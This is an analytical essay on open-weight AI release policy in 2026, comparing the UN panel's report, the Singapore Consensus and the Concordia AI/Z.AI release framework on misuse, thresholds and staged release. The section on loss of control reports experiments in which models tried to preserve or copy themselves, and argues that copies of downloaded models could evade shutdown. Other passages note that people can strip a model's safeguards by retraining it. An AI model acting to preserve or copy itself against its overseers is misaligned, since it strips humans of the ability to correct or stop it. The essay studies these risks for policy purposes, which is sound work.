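In its conclusion, the 2026 Report claims a "high degree of convergence" among contributors on its core findings and names three: capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient. None of these is about whether developers should publish weights, so the claim is not evidence that contributors agree on that question.

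### Criticism and replies

*Beyond the Binary* criticises the wider debate for often treating openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. The paper proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and context of use. By that standard, Section 3.4 is incomplete because it describes seven levels of access without saying which models belong at each.

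The 2026 Report may not recommend policy, which is a fair defence for not proposing tiers. A better defence is that tiers need a reliable way to demonstrate safety, and the Report finds that current tests often fail to provide one. Neither defence explains why the Report dropped the 2025 advice to set a stable limit on risk, which would have been a first step towards tiers.

Other critics think the series takes extreme risks too seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and is a prominent advocate of open AI research, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Most of Section 3.4, which cites a paper on openness that LeCun co-wrote, does not depend on that dispute. People can remove a model's safeguards and keep their copies of it however severe the worst outcome is. The advice on testing is more open to the objection, because its justification is the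 need to avoid catastrophic harm. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept every technical claim in the section and still consider the extra tests a waste of money for most models.

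## After February 2026: the UN panel, the Singapore Consensus and newer evidence

The 2026 Report advised developers not to publish weights without evaluating the risks, but it set no limit on how capable an open-weight model could be. In July 2026, the United Nations panel and an international group of researchers who had met in Singapore that May also published documents that addressed open-weight models. By then the best closed models had become much better at finding flaws in software, and people expected open-weight models to follow. In November, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, cited all three assessments in a framework for deciding which weights to publish.

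### How the UN panel differs from the earlier series

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The members first met in March and had about three months to produce a report. They held more than 60 online meetings and met once in person, for three days. That report is preliminary, and the United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

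In the Bengio-led series, the Chair chooses the writers, and advisers nominated by governments comment on their drafts. The UN panel's members are themselves responsible for the text. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Two are American and two are Chinese. The Americans took part even though the US government had declined to back the 2026 Report.

The panel is not allowed to deal with military uses of AI, but its scope is otherwise wider than that of the earlier reports. It covers benefits in science, health, education and farming, which the 2025 Report had placed outside its remit. It was therefore better placed to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, but it describes both without weighing them. Its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy.

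### Who gains control and who bears the harm

The United Nations panel compares four ways of developing and releasing a model. It uses "open source" for models published with their weights and some of the materials needed to reproduce them, such as training data. In "open development", which is rare, the whole process is public and collaborative.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Open source | Open development |
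|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that outsiders gain | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

On this view, a developer gives up nearly all control over misuse by publishing the weights, and loses little more by also publishing the data. The 2025 Report took much the same position. However, the entry for outsiders' control of closed models is too low, because some companies let customers fine-tune those models.

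One benefit the panel mentions is that developers in poorer countries have adapted open-weight models for uses such as predicting crop yields and reading medical images. It cites two 2023 articles for these examples, one on language models in agricultural advice and one on general-purpose medical AI. Neither title mentions open weights, and the panel does not say how many people use such tools. It also claims that sharing trained models benefits the environment, but gives no figure. The evidence for these benefits is therefore about as weak as in the 2025 Report.

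The panel makes a stronger case on national control. A country that runs a downloaded model can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut it off. This follows from how downloading works, so it doesn't depend on studies. Such control could become more important, since the panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. But a country still needs hardware to run the model. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

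The countries with the most to gain from access may also be the most exposed to misuse. The panel says poorer countries are disproportionately vulnerable because they have less capacity to resist and limit the damage. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and their safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. Wider access alone therefore does not show that a release benefits these countries overall.

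### Losing sight of the model

The United Nations panel raises the loss of traceability in its discussion of how to measure AI's effects. Tests before release are unreliable, so the panel wants researchers to follow how models behave in use, through anonymised usage data from developers and reports of incidents. The developer of a downloaded model has no usage data to share. Victims can still report incidents, but investigators may be unable to tell which model was involved. Researchers will therefore often know least about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

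The panel's example of misuse is weaker than this argument. The panel warns that people could use open models to generate sophisticated malware automatically, and cites the 2026 Report and Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign. But the attackers in that campaign used Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic detected them and intervened. The case shows what attackers can do with a capable model and the value of the oversight that a developer gives up by publishing weights. It isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such a campaign with an open-weight model.

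The panel also discusses risk thresholds, which are limits beyond which a developer adds safeguards or withholds a model. It objects that leading developers define their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. It suggests that international bodies help coordinate standards, so that open innovation is balanced against "the need for harmonized safety benchmarks". A common benchmark would let governments compare how dangerous two models are, but to agree on a threshold they would also have to decide how much danger to accept. The panel calls for common benchmarks much more clearly than it calls for agreement on acceptable danger.

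### The Singapore Consensus

The second document of July 2026 is a research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. It came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came from a similar meeting with participants from 11 countries.

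Contributors to the Singapore Consensus in 2026 included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer had reviewed the 2026 Report. The Singapore Consensus is therefore better evidence than the Report that people at some of the companies publishing leading open-weight models accept these research priorities, though it states that not all contributors agree on how to rank them.

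The largest change from the first edition is that societal resilience is now a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues say they added it because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They apply this reasoning to open-weight models, for which they consider prevention especially difficult. They also list the safety of these models among three research priorities that had become critical in the past year, and estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

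For open-weight models, the Singapore Consensus recommends research on measures that the Second Key Update and the 2026 Report had mostly covered already, such as filtering training data and testing what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm. It adds that managing open-weight risks is an "area of mutual interest", meaning one where rivals lose little by working together, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Developers could, for example, share the filters that remove abuse images and bioweapon protocols from training data, on the grounds that no developer benefits from having such material. That argument is convincing for abuse images but weaker for biology, because existing filters have also removed many harmless documents, and a developer that sells its model to biologists may not want to lose those.

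The Singapore Consensus predicts that some models will enable serious misuse if developers publish the weights, even with safeguards. Keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power, and some models could be dangerous either way. The paper does not say whether openness is good or bad overall. Developers still need a method for deciding which description fits a given model, and the paper lists agreed risk thresholds among the needs common to every area of risk it covers.

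### Images and persuasion

The Singapore Consensus returns to sexual abuse images, which the 2026 Report's section on open weights left out. It says that non-consensual "nudification" and sexual abuse material have greatly increased, and attributes this to open models that make fake video widely accessible and to commercial services without effective safeguards.

They cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase of that size usually means that the starting number was small. The United Nations panel reports that the same charity assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. If all 8,000 had been videos of this kind, the number in 2024 would have been:

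8,000 ÷ 261 ≈ 31

The true starting number was probably lower, since the 8,000 presumably included many still images. The rise is real and serious, but the percentage mostly reflects how new the technology was. Both groups also cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. These figures measure the size of the problem, but none separates open models from closed ones, so they can't be used to estimate how much of it is due to published weights.

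The UN panel also cites research in which fine-tuning could make even small open models as persuasive as the best closed ones. Training a model further after its initial training increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The panel concludes that virtually anyone could run large-scale influence campaigns.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a campaign also has to reach people and hold their attention. But the finding shows a weakness in the usual measure of how far open models trail. An open model can be months behind in general ability and still have no disadvantage in a particular harmful skill, if fine-tuning makes up the difference.

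### When advanced hacking ability becomes downloadable

The most dramatic new evidence of 2026 concerns closed models. On 7 April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations. The United Nations panel reports that, within weeks, advanced models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

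Researchers measure this ability with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders benefited too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

If open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July, one that matches Mythos Preview would have become available to download between early August and early November 2026. That estimate may be too short here, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and could have widened the gap. The Singapore Consensus describes a broad expectation among scientists that abilities at this level will spread, in some cases through open models, and disrupt cybersecurity "within months".

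Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start, which was most useful to those who could act quickly. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, attackers with a downloaded model can no longer exploit it against people who have updated their browsers. A hospital running old software remains exposed, as does any organisation whose suppliers did not have early access. Publishing a similar model would help these organisations find their own flaws, but it would also help attackers from the same day.

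The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. The Singapore Consensus says that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their closed models, and that others are about to publish the weights of similarly capable ones. It warns that a major AI-enabled attack may be possible "within months or years". The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

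The panel's wording fits the published evidence better than the Singapore Consensus's does. The Singapore Consensus relies mainly on risks that developers could not rule out. It also cites two 2026 works on how much AI helps people plan biological attacks, but does not give their results. Its warning is still a reasonable argument for testing before release.

### Stricter triggers for open models

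Concordia AI and Z.AI tried to turn such concerns into a procedure in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It applies only to models near the frontier of dangerous abilities. Developers place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. They may publish a green model's weights in full, but should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. The test has to cover both the version the developer intends to publish and the versions other people could make from the weights.

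The main proposal is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. An invented example shows the reasoning. Say that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model. Its safeguards stop 95% of them, and 2% of those who get through succeed in doing harm:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 success

If the developer published the weights and nothing stopped the 1,000 people, the model would have to be much less useful to them for the result to stay the same:

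1,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 1 success

The success rate has to fall from 2% to 0.1%, so the open model can be at most one-twentieth as useful to an attacker. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only half of the attackers, the limit would be one-half. How much stricter the rule should be therefore depends mostly on how well closed models' safeguards work. Concordia AI and Z.AI do not give a number.

They divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. The most skilled can supply altered models to the rest, so a developer who plans only for the average user will underestimate the risk.

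The threshold also depends on how well society can absorb harm. This is sensible in principle, but the framework does not explain which society it means by "the receiving society" when anyone in the world can download the model. A model might be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and dangerous in one without them, and the developer has to make a single decision for both. Given what the UN panel found about poorer countries, a threshold based on average resilience would leave the weakest countries exposed, while one based on the weakest could block most releases.

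Z.AI offers its model GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. It first gave selected security partners access for testing, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time and lets the developer stop if the tests go badly. Once the weights are public, the risk is the same as if the company had published them on the first day, except for whatever the testers and defenders fixed.

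The framework is still a notable change. According to the Second Key Update, Zhipu had no published safety framework, and a year later it had helped write one specifically for open weights. But the document consists of recommendations, and each developer applies the thresholds to its own models, the arrangement the UN panel had criticised.

### What the framework took from the assessments

Concordia AI and Z.AI use the three assessments as evidence that scientists agree that managing these risks is urgent. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* overstates its sources in two places.

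First, the framework cites the 2026 Report for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, then turns directly to frontier models. The 2026 Report limited that statement to models too weak to be dangerous. Because the framework omits this condition, the statement seems to cover frontier models, which the Report had excluded.

The second concerns the framework's claim that the UN panel argues shared and standardised risk thresholds are "urgently needed". The panel asked mainly for common standards and benchmarks. The Singapore Consensus would have been a better source, since it lists agreed thresholds as a priority.

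One of these changes favours openness and the other caution, so they do not suggest a consistent bias. But they show that a carefully worded claim can lose its qualifications when other people use it.

The agreement between the three assessments is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio had a leading role in all three. The UN panel cites the 2026 Report for its warning about the malicious use of open models. Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI contributed to both the Singapore Consensus and the framework, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Consensus, commented on the framework. The shared conclusions may still be right, but they don't count as three separate findings.

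### Why loss of control is missing

The framework identifies risks from misuse and accidents but not from loss of control. Concordia AI and Z.AI say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control a greater risk than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

The decision is a defensible reading of the evidence. The Singapore Consensus reports experiments in which models tried to preserve themselves or copy themselves elsewhere, but it treats these as signs of particular abilities and does not conclude that current systems could escape human control. The experiments also do not show that publishing weights makes such behaviour more likely. Openness could even reduce the risk, because some research on how a model reasons and whether it deceives people requires access to its weights.

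A plausible counterargument is that developers can shut down a closed model on their own servers if it begins to act against its instructions, but nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model. An agent running on public weights would also not need to steal them to copy itself. This argument is based on how release works rather than on measurements, but so was much of the early case about misuse. For an irreversible decision such as release, waiting for substantial evidence is less cautious than the policy the framework applies to biology and hacking.

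The framework is not fully consistent on this point either. Its list of risks to look for omits loss of control, but the red lines it adopts from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory include it. A developer who followed the document closely would therefore have to suspend the release of a model that crossed that line.

### Too strict or too weak

Critics of stricter rules can find support in the framework. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also argue that defenders can run these models on their own systems and respond to attacks faster. Someone who gives these points more weight could reasonably conclude that lower thresholds would deprive many defenders of a useful tool in order to slow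 down a few attackers who have other options.

The argument about cost will weaken as smaller models catch up. The argument about defenders is harder to settle because it depends on whether they patch flaws faster than attackers find them, which varies between, for example, a browser company and a small hospital.

Other critics would find the framework too permissive. Its three zones resemble the release tiers that *Beyond the Binary* proposes, but they are only as reliable as the tests used to assign models to them.

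Those tests are the weak point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, staged release and tracking models after release. One is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless, filtered data. Concordia AI and Z.AI are more confident, writing that nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. That is true, but a developer who has filtered the data cannot yet be certain what the model has learned, and someone else can still teach it the abilities it lacks.

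Under the framework, developers should report wider uncertainty for open models than for closed ones, which accounts for some of this. A cautious developer could respond by leaving a larger margin below the threshold, but the framework sets no penalty and no outside body has to approve the decision, so a developer in a hurry could report the same uncertainty and publish the model anyway.

Concordia AI and Z.AI want hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take over some of the oversight of models after release. They concede that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar problem across AI as a whole. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and knew how to reduce them, but companies had too little commercial reason to act. Bengio and colleagues conclude that better technical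 methods will not be enough without policies that require developers to use them.
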